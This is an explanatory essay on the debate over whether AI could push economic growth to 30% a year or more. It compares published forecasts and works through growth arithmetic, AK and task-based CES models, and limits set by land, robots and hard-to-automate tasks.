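# Explosive Growth from AI: The Dispute over Physical Bottlenecks

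## What each side predicts and how to compare the forecasts

Explosive growth from artificial intelligence is the hypothesis that AI will raise world output growth to 30% a year or more, about ten times its present pace. Its supporters argue that countries can build more machines but not more workers, and that the shortage of workers limits the value of extra machines. AI that could do human work, both at a desk and through robots on a building site, would remove that limit. The argument against it is largely that physical bottlenecks, which are scarce inputs such as manual work, machinery, energy, minerals, construction and experiment time, hold back total output however good the software becomes. Many economists therefore expect growth in rich countries to stay near 2% a year, or to rise to perhaps 4 or 5%.

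People at AI companies have made some of the highest forecasts. The economists Moll and Imas (2026) collected several in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that AI could push growth to 10–15% a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* that the decade ahead could bring growth of 30% or more. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advises people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s. Moll and Imas consider growth above 10% "extremely unlikely" within 10–15 years.

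Others have built models or done calculations. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), by the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti, simulates the American economy under slow and fast automation. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026), by Korinek, Jones and colleagues for Anthropic's research institute, works out three scenarios for the American economy. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (2021), by Davidson for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, assesses the whole hypothesis. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), by Binder, examines how fast an economy without human workers could expand. AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive cost. The best-known low estimate, by the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu (2024), concerns total factor productivity, or TFP, the part of output growth that growth in labour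 and capital does not explain.

| Author | Date | Quantity | Horizon | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 2024 | US TFP higher by at most 0.71% in total | 10 years | AI affects 4.6% of tasks |
| Jones and Tonetti, slow case | March 2026 | US growth of 2.5% a year | By 2075 | AI continues the past pattern of automation |
| Jones and Tonetti, fast case | March 2026 | US growth above 6%, then near 10% a year | 2030, then 2040 | All machines improve as fast as computers have |
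| Moll and Imas | September 2026 | GDP growth of 4–5% a year as a reasonable baseline | 10–15 years | Advanced economies; "not making a forecast" |
| Korinek and colleagues | September 2026 | US GDP 1.6%, 8.3% or 32% above its path without AI | 2030 | Three speeds of AI progress in cognitive work, no robots |
| Amodei | February 2026 | Growth of 10–15% a year | None given | AI "could" do this |
| Aschenbrenner | 2024 | Growth of 30% a year and beyond | The decade ahead | AI passes human ability |
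| Davidson | 2021 | About 30% probability that world output grows by over 30% a year | By 2100 | None; over one in three given advanced AI |
| Binder | August 2026 | Physical output doubles roughly every year | After full automation, no date | AGI exists; production methods of 2017 |

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, a set of slides for a talk in May, Jones (2026) raised the fast case to 7.3% growth in 2030 and 13% in 2040. Bayesian Investor, a blogger who attended a similar talk, still found this too cautious. *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) puts growth in 2040 at 30% or more, because the blogger expects automation to come earlier than Jones does.

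### Different questions

Much of the spread in the table arises because the forecasters are estimating different things. Most of them forecast GDP, the market value of everything an economy produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. Binder forecasts physical output, such as the quantity of steel, motors and electricity. He declines to convert it into GDP, because goods that machines make without human help would become so cheap that today's prices would be a poor guide to their value. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a rough research note, counts robots, and tentatively estimates that their number would first double in around a year under full automation. The world's stock of robots last took six years to double. Neither Binder's forecast nor Forethought's directly contradicts a forecast of 5% GDP growth.

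The forecasts also cover different places. Jones and Tonetti model the United States, and Moll and Imas write about advanced economies. Davidson forecasts gross world product, which grows at about 3% a year because it includes population growth and catch-up by poorer countries. He also thinks only one country would need to remove the obstacles to growth for explosive growth to occur. If that country were not the United States, world output could take off while American growth stayed ordinary for years.

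The forecasts also cover different periods. Davidson's runs to the end of the century, while Moll and Imas refuse to argue about 2080 or 2100 and end theirs in roughly 2041. Davidson read the trends in American macroeconomic data as a sign that explosive growth would not arrive before about that date, twenty years after he wrote. The best-known report in favour of explosive growth and the most prominent recent essay against it were therefore surprisingly close on the period they both cover, though Davidson was writing before the AI systems of the past few years existed.

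The last difference is between a forecast and a conditional claim. Binder assumes AGI and asks what follows. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to their scenarios. To turn a conditional claim into a forecast, one multiplies:

P(explosive growth) = P(advanced AI arrives in time) × P(explosive growth, given that AI)

Davidson gave the first factor more than 30% and the second more than one third, which multiply to at least about 10%. His own best estimate was about 30%. Someone who accepted every step of Binder's calculation but gave AGI a 20% chance of arriving by 2035 must put the chance of explosive growth by that year below 20%, because building the robots takes time. Binder himself expects the economy's total output to take several years to double for the first time.

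Some disagreements remain after all this. Aschenbrenner's forecast differs from Moll and Imas's by a factor of six, though both cover the same decade and roughly the same quantity.

### Growth arithmetic

Growth compounds, so small differences in the rate become very large differences in the result. An economy that grows at an annual rate *g* for *n* years ends up (1 + *g*)ⁿ times its original size. Economists often use a continuous rate *r* instead, which treats growth as happening at every instant and not in yearly steps. The conversions are

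r = ln(1 + g),  T = ln 2 / r ≈ 0.693 / r,  g = 2^(1/T) − 1

where *T* is the doubling time in years.

| Annual growth | Continuous rate | Doubling time | Size after 15 years (today = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1.98% | 35 years | 1.35 |
| 4.7% | 4.6% | 15 years | 2 |
| 10% | 9.5% | 7.3 years | 4.2 |
| 15% | 14.0% | 5.0 years | 8.1 |
| 16.6% | 15.4% | 4.5 years | 10 |
| 30% | 26.2% | 2.6 years | 51 |
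| 100% | 69.3% | 1 year | 32,768 |

Annual and continuous growth figures are nearly the same at low rates but differ substantially at high ones. A continuous rate of 69% equals an annual rate of about 100%, so a reader who mistakes it for an annual 69% will badly understate the claim. The common method of estimating doubling time by dividing 70 by the growth rate is also inaccurate at high rates. For 100% annual growth, it gives 0.7 years, when the correct answer is one year.

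Forecasts given as doubling times also need converting to annual growth rates before they can be compared. Binder calculates that an automated economy that reinvested only half its output would double every 20 months, which is growth of 52% a year. Doubling every two years is 41% a year. Moll and Imas read Douglas's "doublings" as 100% a year, but Douglas attaches no period to the word. Doubling every five years would be 15% a year, the top of Amodei's range.

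Moll and Imas recommend first estimating how much richer people will be in 15 years, and only then working out the growth rate. Doubling income in that time sounds like a lot, but it requires growth of only 4.7% a year. At 16.6% a year, income would grow tenfold in 15 years and a hundredfold in 30. The exercise is a good check on anyone who predicts 15% growth without thinking through what it implies. It is weaker as evidence, because people's intuition about a tenfold increase is no better trained than their intuition about a growth rate.

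A single forecast can also include both levels and growth rates. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, American GDP in 2030 is 32% higher than it would be without AI. Spread evenly over four years, that is an extra 7 percentage points of growth a year, but most of the gain comes at the end, and growth in 2030 reaches 15%. In their middle scenario, GDP in 2030 is 8.3% higher than it would be without AI, which averages about 2 extra points a year.

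### What growth consists of

Growth economists start from a production function, a formula that turns inputs into output. The textbook version is

Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α)

*Y* is output. *K* is capital, meaning machines, buildings and equipment. *L* is labour, the hours people work, and *A* is the level of technology. The exponent *α* is capital's cost share, the fraction of spending on inputs that goes to capital. In the United States it is about 0.4; Korinek and colleagues put labour's share at 60%.

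Doubling both capital and labor doubles output, since a second identical factory with a second identical crew makes as much as the first. Doubling capital alone, with *α* at 0.4, multiplies output by only 2^0.4, or about 1.32, because the same workers now have twice as many machines to run. Economists call this diminishing returns to capital.

In terms of growth rates the formula becomes

growth of Y = growth of A + α × growth of K + (1 − α) × growth of L

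Suppose that capital grows by 3% a year, hours of work by 0.5% and output by 2.5%. Capital then accounts for 1.2 percentage points of output growth, labour for 0.3 and TFP growth for the remaining 1. Economists don't observe TFP directly, so they measure its growth as this remainder, which includes the effects of better technology and better management as well as any errors in the data.

Recent work on automation divides the economy further, into tasks. In Jones and Tonetti's farming example, tilling the soil is one task, which people once did by hand, later with an ox and plough, and now with a tractor that steers by GPS. A firm automates a task when a machine can do it more cheaply than a worker. How much the economy gains depends partly on the task's share of total costs and partly on how well doing more of one task makes up for doing less of another.

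Technology comes largely from research. Unlike a machine, an idea can be used by any number of people at once. In *The Great Inflection?* (Clancy and Besiroglu, 2023), a published debate, Tamay Besiroglu of the research group Epoch AI gives the example of the chain rule in calculus and contrasts it with a building, which has less room for each person as more people move in. One discovery can therefore raise productivity everywhere. *The Outlook for Long-Term Economic Growth* (Jones, 2023) concludes that the number of people searching for ideas worldwide limits how fast living standards can grow in the long run. If AI can do the searching, the number of searchers no longer depends on births.

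### Acemoglu's estimate and the two clusters

Acemoglu's forecast is based entirely on cost shares. He used Hulten's theorem, under which a small cost saving in one part of the economy raises overall productivity by the saving times that part's share of total costs. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) lists the inputs. Earlier research had found that AI could help with about 20% of American tasks, and that firms could profitably automate 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. The average saving in labour costs was 27%. Labour makes up a little over half of costs, so the saving in total costs is nearer 15%. Multiplying that by 4.6% gives a productivity gain of about 0.7%. Acemoglu then cut the result to below 0.53% because the early evidence came from easy-to-learn tasks.

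Those are totals for a decade. The yearly effect is about 0.07 points, too small to find in the statistics.

The calculation is correct, but its inputs describe the AI of 2023. Binder objects that it holds that year's capabilities fixed for ten years, and in August 2026 he reported that researchers at the leading AI companies had largely stopped writing their own code. The estimate is now best read as what the first chatbots would have added if nobody had improved them. Even then, it is sensitive to how the literature is read. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put their own reading of the same literature into the same formula and got a median of 0.68 points a year, nearly ten times as much.

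Cunningham's compilation, a draft from November 2025, covers 14 forecasts published since March 2023. In twelve, AI adds between 0.07 and 2.8 percentage points to annual growth. The other two forecasts are 18% and 30%. *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (Shenk 2026) puts the resulting gap in projected American output at nearly a quadrillion dollars by 2035. That figure must be cumulative, because ten years of 30% growth would raise annual US GDP from about $30 trillion to only about $400 trillion.

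The twelve forecasts in the lower cluster are not all independent. The estimates for the euro area and for Europe from economists at the European Central Bank and the International Monetary Fund reuse Acemoglu's framework, and the Penn Wharton Budget Model uses his assumption that firms will automate 23% of exposed tasks. Goldman Sachs's forecast of 1.5 points leaves out physical and outdoor work. These forecasters mostly estimated how much a given list of AI abilities would save, and that method cannot produce explosive growth whatever numbers go into it.

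The upper cluster has the opposite weakness, since both of its numbers are conditional on rapid and very wide automation and neither comes with a probability that it will happen. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh get growth of 18% a year in a scenario where AI automates every task within 20 years. The 30% figure is the output of Epoch AI's GATE model under its default settings. Epoch AI's *AI and Explosive Growth Redux* describes growth above 20% in that model with only 30% of tasks automated, which surprised the model's builders. Ege Erdil, the model's lead author, does not himself predict 30% growth in the United States over the next ten years.

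Work from 2026 has begun to fill the empty middle of the range of forecasts. Jones and Tonetti's fast case, Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, and Amodei's figure of 10–15% all fall there.

### The historical record

American income per head has grown at a steady rate of about 2% a year for 150 years, which has multiplied it nearly twentyfold. The economist Timothy Taylor, on his blog Conversable Economist, quotes Jones's list of innovations from that period: electric light, the internal combustion engine, antibiotics, the transistor, the personal computer and the internet. None of them changed the long-run growth rate. A desktop computer today has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet growth has stayed near 2% throughout that time.

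Jones offers two readings of this. AI may affect growth as the earlier inventions did, or those inventions may have kept growth from slowing down and AI may be the next one needed to do so. On either reading, 2% growth is the natural default, and a forecaster who departs from it needs to explain what makes AI different from electricity.

Data over a longer period, by contrast, lend some support to a forecast of explosive growth. In the data Davidson uses, growth of world output first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The first tenfold increase took more than six thousand years and the second about five hundred. Extrapolating this pattern naively gives 30% growth within a few decades, but there are good reasons not to do so. Estimates of output in the ancient world are very shaky, and Davidson reports that Ben Garfinkel, who analysed the question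 at greater length, came to a different conclusion on whether growth was accelerating before the industrial revolution. Growth at the technological frontier has also not sped up since about 1900. Davidson puts more weight on the recent data for near-term forecasts and more on the long series for distant ones. That seems right, and it means the long series should have little influence on forecasts for the 2030s.

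Double-digit growth has precedents in Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and China, as Besiroglu points out. China's GDP grew by an average of 9.5% a year from 1979 to 2018, making its economy more than thirty times larger. These economies were catching up, so they could adopt machines and methods that richer countries had already developed, which an economy at the frontier cannot do. Still, East Asia shows that factories, ports, power stations and cities can expand at close to 10% a year for decades with human workers building them, though explosive growth would have to be three times as fast.

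### Where the sides stand

The dispute does not divide neatly between economists and technologists. Korinek, who has published the 18% scenario, and Jones, who stresses the tasks that hold growth back, wrote the Anthropic scenarios together. Moll and Imas call themselves extremely bullish on AI. They also say that nothing in growth theory keeps growth in single digits, and that an ordinary textbook model produces an explosion with innocuous-looking numbers, but they doubt that all of the model's assumptions would hold at once. Moll has bet money against explosive growth in the *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), whose terms imply a 20% chance that American GDP per head grows by 15% within a year by the end of 2033. Jones (2026), in an essay also called *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, thinks it "distinctly possible" that automating intelligence will speed up growth, though only after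 most of the remaining human tasks have been automated.

The proponents also hedge. Davidson calls explosive growth "plausible but far from certain" and finds stagnation plausible too. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) examined nine counterarguments, from regulation to production bottlenecks, and concluded that these do not decisively rule out a tenfold acceleration, which is a much weaker claim than predicting one.

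The debate between Besiroglu and the economist Matt Clancy gives the cleanest measure of the gap, because the two agreed on the question beforehand. They assumed AI that can perform most or all human tasks, and defined "explosive" growth as at least ten times the past century's rate, or about 20% a year, for at least a decade. Besiroglu put the probability at 65% and Clancy at 10–20%. Clancy expects many small obstacles to add up, in materials, data, waiting time, regulation and people's preference for dealing with other people, though he doesn't think any one of them would be enough to prevent explosive growth. Besiroglu concedes that these obstacles exist and ends by calling any probability from 25% to 75% reasonable. His case rests on investment being able to multiply AI workers as fast as the chips they run on, which has never been possible with human workers.

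## Why growth accelerates when machines replace labour

The argument that AI could speed up growth tenfold uses ordinary economics. It starts from the textbook production function, Y = A × K^α × L^(1−α), and drops one assumption, that only people can supply the labour, L.

### More machines, same workers

When the workforce is fixed, capital has diminishing returns. If α, capital's share of costs, is 0.35, doubling the capital stock raises output by only 27%, and doubling output takes more than seven times as much capital.

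Machines also wear out, which economists call depreciation. If the workforce and technology stay the same, depreciation eventually stops growth. For example, an economy with 300 units of capital might produce 100 units of output a year. If it reinvests 20% of its output, or 20 units, and loses 5% of its capital, or 15 units, its capital grows by 5 units, or 1.7%. Output grows more slowly, so capital per unit of output climbs from three towards four. At four, depreciation equals investment and growth stops, with output only 17% above its starting level. Even if people reinvested everything, output would level off at 2.8 times its starting level. Rich countries have kept growing because better technology has made each worker more productive.

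### Machines as the workforce

Davidson imagines that Google announces robots that can do any human worker's job for less money. Total labour then equals human labour plus robot labour, and firms can increase it by building robots. Labour becomes an accumulable input, meaning one that grows when people reinvest output. Because robots can staff a second factory, doubling the machinery and the robots doubles output, so capital per unit of output stops rising.

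Economists call this the AK model. Each year the economy adds *s* × *Y* to its capital and loses *δ* × *K*. Dividing by *K* gives the growth rate of capital, and since output is proportional to capital, output grows at the same rate:

g = s/v − δ

Here *s* is the share of output reinvested, *v* is the capital-output ratio *K*/*Y*, and *δ* is the depreciation rate. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, interpret 1/*v* as the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. The table keeps *v* at 3 and *δ* at 5%.

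| Share of output reinvested | Human workforce: output levels off at (today = 1) | Machine workforce: growth per year | Machine workforce: doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 | 1.7% | 42 years |
| 50% | 1.9 | 11.7% | 6.3 years |
| 100% | 2.8 | 28.3% | 2.8 years |

These figures are an illustration, not a forecast. They leave out new technology, land, and construction delays, and in the last row nobody consumes anything. A ratio of 3 is roughly what the United States has today, with people supplying the labour. Machines that replaced those people would also count as capital, which could raise *v*, while cheap and productive machines would lower it. If half of output is reinvested, growth is 3.3% a year with a *v* of 6 and 28% with a *v* of 1.5.

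In every row of the table, the growth rate is constant and below 30%. Explosive growth therefore requires cheaper machines or improving technology as well as the replacement of labour.

### Increasing returns

AI workers could also do research. Doubling the machines and robots doubles output even without new discoveries, and any discoveries raise output further. Economists call this increasing returns to scale.

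Davidson argues that the same mechanism drove growth before about 1880. More output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output further. Then birth rates in rich countries began to fall as incomes rose, and growth stopped accelerating. AI workers would restore the link between output and the number of minds. Some of his evidence comes from the economist Michael Kremer, who compared five regions that had no contact with one another after about 10,000 BCE. Their order by technology in 1500 matched their order by initial population exactly. Five regions is a small sample, though, and Eurasia, the most advanced, may also have started with better plants and animals to domesticate.

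Discoveries also get harder to make, which works against acceleration. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, use an estimate of US research productivity to calculate that growth still accelerates if the exponent on all physical inputs together is above 0.68. At 0.68, doubling those inputs raises output by 60%. If an identical second factory makes as much as the first, the exponent is 1, well above the threshold.

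The acceleration is gradual, however. With an exponent of 1, their formula implies that each doubling of output eventually raises the growth rate by about 18%, so output would have to grow about seventeenfold before the growth rate doubled. The growth rate just after automation therefore matters a great deal, and it depends on what the machines cost.

Growth that keeps accelerating in this way ends in a finite-time singularity. If output first doubles in ten years and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, output becomes infinite after twenty years. David Roodman, a colleague of Davidson's, fitted a model to world output since 10,000 BCE, and its projected output becomes infinite in 2047. Davidson thinks such a model must fail before that date, because physical limits would break the loop first. He compares the model to Newton's mechanics, which work well until objects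 approach the speed of light. The comparison is a good reason not to discard the model, but it doesn't show how much growth would come before the limits.

### A growing AI workforce and a one-time surge

Erdil and Besiroglu's second argument does without new technology. They let firms divide investment between ordinary capital and AI workers, and find that growth exceeds 30% a year when

cost of one AI worker ≤ $150,000 × s^(10/7)

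They estimate the cost of replacing a worker from the computing power of the human brain. If the brain does 10^15 calculations a second, the hardware to match it cost about $15,000 at 2023 prices. An economy that reinvests 20% of its output, an ordinary rate, then passes the threshold. If the brain does ten times as many calculations, the hardware costs $150,000 and the economy would have to reinvest all its output. The price of computation was halving about every two and a half years, and at that rate the cost would fall back to $15,000 in under a decade.

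But the $15,000 pays only for computing. Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that they left out robots, and mention that an industrial welding robot costs on the order of $100,000. Adding one robot per AI worker would raise the required rate of reinvestment from 20% to 83%. Robots may get much cheaper as factories make more of them, but unless they do, the calculation applies mainly to office work. Erdil and Besiroglu also find that growth falls by roughly 40% when investment takes about three years to respond. They consider that small enough to ignore, although it would turn 30% growth into less than 19%.

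Their third argument, which they trust less than the other two, is that AI could cause a single large jump in output. In their example, AI makes 90% of tasks almost free, people move to the other 10%, and output rises a hundredfold. That is growth of 58% a year if it takes ten years, but less than 10% a year if it takes fifty, so growth is explosive only if the jump takes less than about 18 years. The result depends heavily on how well one task can substitute for another. It also assumes almost unlimited machine effort on the automated tasks, though they estimate that all the world's computers at the time could run at most 100 million human-equivalent workers.

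### The counterarguments they took most seriously

Erdil and Besiroglu gave each of their nine counterarguments a probability of preventing explosive growth. Five got 10–33%:

- regulation
- scarce inputs such as land and energy
- slow automation
- AI that does not reliably do what people want (the alignment problem)
- growth statistics that miss the change

They gave only 1–10% to unexpectedly hard research, people's preference for human-made goods, the failure of earlier inventions to speed up growth, and fundamental physical limits. Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, a summary of the paper, calls regulation, slow automation and alignment the strongest of the nine objections.

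Automation may be too slow to cause explosive growth if general-purpose robotics takes decades longer than the automation of office work, because the gains would be spread out. A ten-thousandfold rise in output over 80 years is only about 12% a year. Erdil and Besiroglu answer that automating the last tasks is worth the most because it removes the last bottlenecks, so even a slow process could end in very fast growth. In response to the objection that regulation could prevent such growth, they point out that from the 1780s Britain banned the export of machinery and the emigration of skilled workers, but smugglers got both out anyway.

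They estimate that explosive growth this century is "about as likely as not", which on their scale means 33–66%, if AI can do most or all tasks. They call anything below 20% unreasonably low. If each of the first five objections had a 20% chance of preventing explosive growth, each of the other four had a 5% chance, and all were independent, the chance that none would prevent it would be 27%. Their estimate is higher because they think the objections share causes. For example, if AI workers are very good at solving problems, they will get around several bottlenecks at once. That is plausible, but it is a judgement rather than a result of the models.

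Davidson found three objections partly convincing: no large sector was growing explosively, a few tasks might resist automation, and a human economy might be unable to grow that fast. He thought it less than 50% likely that some bottleneck would prevent 30% growth. He also wrote that he had spent very little time on that question, which now divides the two sides most.

### The knife-edge objection

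*The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), an essay from the Foundation for American Innovation, a Washington think tank, objects that output in the AK model stays proportional to capital only if the exponent on capital is exactly 1. If the exponent is slightly lower, growth eventually fades, and if it is slightly higher, output shoots up to infinity. Robert Solow, a founder of modern growth theory, remarked of an early AK model that one would have to believe in the "tooth fairy" to expect such luck.

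The exact exponent on capital, which here includes machine workers, determines whether growth lasts forever, but it matters much less for the next few decades. The table below repeats the earlier example with half of output reinvested and no new technology, using different values of the exponent.

| Exponent on capital | Growth at the start | Growth once capital is ten times larger | Increase in capital at which growth stops |
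|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11.7% | 11.7% | Never stops |
| 0.95 | 11.1% | 9.4% | 29 billion times |
| 0.9 | 10.5% | 7.4% | 170,000 times |
| 0.68 | 7.9% | 2.0% | 43 times |
| 0.35 (human workforce) | 4.1% | Not reached | 6.4 times |

An exponent of 0.95 changes little within a lifetime, while one of 0.68 ends fast growth early unless technology also improves. The knife-edge is therefore a good objection to using the AK model to explain perfectly steady growth, and Davidson makes that objection himself. He finds that most models need a similar coincidence to produce the steady 2% growth of the past 150 years, and concludes that steady growth may not last either.

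The Foundation for American Innovation essay makes a better point about research. Erdil and Besiroglu's threshold of 0.68 assumes that research stays as productive as it has been in the United States. The essay expects the return on extra researchers to fall towards zero as AI multiplies them. If so, an exponent below 1 would no longer be enough for acceleration. The essay also warns against generalising from one industry. A pizzeria can reinvest its profits in making pizza more efficiently, but customers tire of pizza and switch to hamburgers, and knowing how to make one helps little with the other. This objection is weaker against AI that can work in every sector than against growth driven by one. The essay expects AI to speed up growth for a time, perhaps dramatically, but not to a sustained 30%.

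### Land

Land is one reason for the exponent on machines to be below 1. Nobody can build more land, so if it accounts for 5% of costs, the exponent is at most 0.95.

Trammell and Korinek calculate how this affects long-run growth when technology improves at a steady rate. Growth settles at that rate divided by the share of costs that does not go to capital. With human workers, capital's share is about a third, so technology that improves by 1% a year gives growth of 1.5%. If machines replace all the workers, only land's 5% does not go to capital, and the same progress gives growth of 20%. If land's share were 10%, growth would be half as fast. Growth can still be far faster than today's with a fixed input such as land, if that input's share of costs is small.

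That calculation assumes that land's share of income stays constant as everything else expands. If firms cannot economise on land, its share will rise and it will eventually stop growth. Trammell and Korinek think this is a long way off. Natural resources now take less than 5% of income, with no clear upward trend, and people use energy at less than one five-thousandth of the rate at which sunlight reaches the ground. Erdil and Besiroglu note that built-up areas cover only about 1.5 million of the world's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land. They estimate that land and energy would allow at least a hundredfold increase in output, even if they were used no more efficiently than now. Growth of 30% a year would multiply output a hundredfold in about 18 years, so land could end an explosion fairly soon but would not prevent one.

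Some other scarce input might limit growth once machines replace labour. Erdil and Besiroglu reason that growth has accelerated about thirtyfold since the agricultural era and has run into one new bottleneck, population. A simple statistical rule gives a 40% chance of meeting another before growth rises tenfold. They settle on a lower probability because they couldn't find a specific input that seemed likely to become a bottleneck.

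### Benjamin Jones's review

Benjamin Jones of Northwestern University, not the Jones of the Stanford simulations, reviewed Davidson's report in 2021 and called 30% growth very unlikely. Davidson had argued that growth could rise tenfold again, as it did from 0.3% to 3%. Jones replied that the ratio depends on the starting point, because growth rose a hundredfold if measured from 0.03%. He said the only reliable finding is that growth once increased by about three percentage points. Davidson accepted part of this, but answered that an economist in 1600 could have used the same reasoning to dismiss 3% growth.

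Jones's more important objection is that doubling all inputs does not necessarily give people twice as much of what they want. If AI replaced every driver and factories then doubled the number of self-driving cars, nobody would arrive sooner and traffic might get worse. A large improvement in travel requires a faster vehicle and new infrastructure, just as the aeroplane needed airports. The AK model does not account for this difference between adding people and adding robots. When the number of people doubles, the extra output can be the same goods for twice as many customers. Adding robots brings no new customers, so the extra output has to be something that the existing people want more of.

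Erdil and Besiroglu recognise this problem, and they and Davidson answer that most people have far less than the rich already have. Average world output per person was about $10,000 a year, and some people consume $1 million. Raising everyone to that level would be a hundredfold increase without any new inventions. Jones countered that poor countries lag mostly because of weak property rights, corruption and conflict, and that nobody had explained how AI would fix those. He allowed that 30% growth for a limited period, such as a decade, was more plausible than sustained growth at that rate. The definition of explosive growth requires only a limited period, so Jones and Davidson disagreed less than their headline views suggest.

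### Physical work as well as office work

The argument depends on machines replacing labour in physical production as well as in offices. Suppose labour receives 65% of income, half of it for office work, and AI replaces only that half. The exponent on capital rises from 0.35 to 0.675, which is just short of Erdil and Besiroglu's threshold for acceleration and almost exactly the 0.68 row of the table above. Growth starts near 8% and falls to about 2% by the time capital has grown tenfold. This is a generous case, because in the formula office work substitutes for physical work fairly easily.

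Trammell and Korinek reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. Automating production alone would greatly speed up growth, because machines could then build more machines, but automating research alone might not. The most important work to automate is making capital goods: mining, smelting, construction, and the manufacture of chips and robots. If machines did all of that while people still staffed restaurants and hospitals, the capital stock could multiply quickly, but consumption would grow much more slowly. If capital grew by 30% a year and α were 0.35, consumption would grow by about 10% a year.

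The machines must also be cheap enough for firms to use. Trammell and Korinek point out that if robots can do all work at any fixed price, rising wages will eventually make them worth buying. But if a robot costs ten times as much as a worker does today, wages that rise by 2% a year will take 116 years to match its cost. The price of the robots has to fall for explosive growth to happen within a few decades.

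## How tasks that machines cannot do limit output

The textbook production function assumes that more capital can always make up for less labour, so one worker with enough machines could produce any amount of output. This assumption favours fast growth, and economists who doubt that AI will cause explosive growth mostly reject it. They treat production as a set of tasks that all have to get done, so a builder who gets free architectural drawings, for example, still has to pour the foundations.

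Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this argument to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, circulated in 2017 and published in 2019. Benjamin Jones also reviewed Davidson's report, and Charles Jones later worked with Tonetti. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), they found that the sectors that are hardest to improve limit growth even if AI takes over the work of having ideas. They also noted that growth could still explode if AI fully automated both production and research. They called the hard tasks "bottlenecks", while Charles Jones and Tonetti prefer "weak links". In his talks, Charles Jones uses the example of the space shuttle Challenger, which was lost because of one faulty rubber seal.

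### The formula for unlimited automation

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. If a task becomes 1% cheaper relative to the others, firms use about σ% more of it relative to them. When σ is 0.5, halving a task's price leads firms to use 41% more of it, so they spend 29% less on it. When σ is 1, their spending on it stays the same, and when σ is above 1, it rises.

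Economists put this into a CES function (for "constant elasticity of substitution"):

Y^((σ−1)/σ) = a₁ × Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + a₂ × Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …

*Y₁* and *Y₂* are the amounts of each task, and *a₁* and *a₂* are weights. When σ is below 1, the exponent is negative, so as the amount of one task grows, its term shrinks towards zero. The other terms do not change, so output stays finite.

Now let AI make some tasks infinitely productive, and let *s* be their share of total costs. In a competitive market, each task's cost share equals its term as a fraction of the whole sum. The automated tasks' terms vanish, which leaves 1 − *s* of the original sum:

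Y_new^((σ−1)/σ) = (1 − s) × Y_old^((σ−1)/σ)

Y_new / Y_old = (1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

At σ = 0.5, output behaves like the average speed of a journey. If a third of the travelling time is on the motorway and the car becomes infinitely fast there, the rest of the trip still takes as long as before, so the total time falls by a third and the average speed rises 1.5-fold.

Jones and Tonetti derived this result in terms of cost shares, which the national accounts record. Earlier versions used the fraction of tasks that machines do, which is hard to observe. Jones and Tonetti apply the formula to software, which accounts for about 2% of American GDP. Infinitely productive software would raise GDP by 0.9% at σ = 0.3, 2% at 0.5 and 6% at 0.75. The 2% share covers the software industry's output, so it leaves out programmers who work for banks or carmakers, but even a 6% share would raise GDP by only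 6.4% at σ = 0.5.

Their bigger case is all cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do on a computer. Labour receives about two thirds of GDP, and they assume that half of this pays for cognitive work, so *s* is one third. If a machine did that third of the economy's work for free, output would grow by a factor of 1.19 at σ = 0.3 (they round the gain to 18%), 1.5 at 0.5 and 3.4 at 0.75. Spread over ten years, these one-off gains amount to extra growth of 1.8%, 4.1% or 13% a year.

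### Where the replaced workers go

The calculation assumes that the cognitive workers whom AI replaces do nothing afterwards and that the stock of machines stays the same. Both assumptions lower the result.

Suppose machine tasks, cognitive labour and physical labour each account for a third of costs, and all workers earn the same wage. There are then as many cognitive workers as physical workers, so moving every cognitive worker into physical work doubles physical labour. With σ = 0.5, 1/Y = 1/3 + 1/3 + 1/3 = 1 before automation. If automation makes cognitive work unlimited, its third disappears, and doubling physical labour halves another third, so 1/Y = 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2 and output doubles. If machine tasks also become unlimited, only the 1/6 remains and output rises sixfold.

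| After AI makes cognitive work unlimited | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No workers move | 1.19 | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| All cognitive workers move to physical work | 1.48 | 2 | 4.7 |
| They move, and machines grow in step with output | 2.7 | 4 | 16 |
| They move, and machine tasks become unlimited | 3.2 | 6 | 54 |

The assumption of equal thirds is not critical. Korinek and colleagues assign labour 60% of income and classify 62% of workers as cognitive. With their shares, the figures in the second row become 1.45, 2.1 and 5.6.

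The third row is the most realistic of the four over the longer run, because firms would build more machines as output grew. The last row is a ceiling that output in this example can exceed only if physical workers become more numerous or more productive. If the economy took ten years to reach the ceiling, growth would average 12% a year at σ = 0.3, 20% at 0.5 and 49% at 0.75. Ten years of 30% growth would be possible only if σ were at least 0.64.

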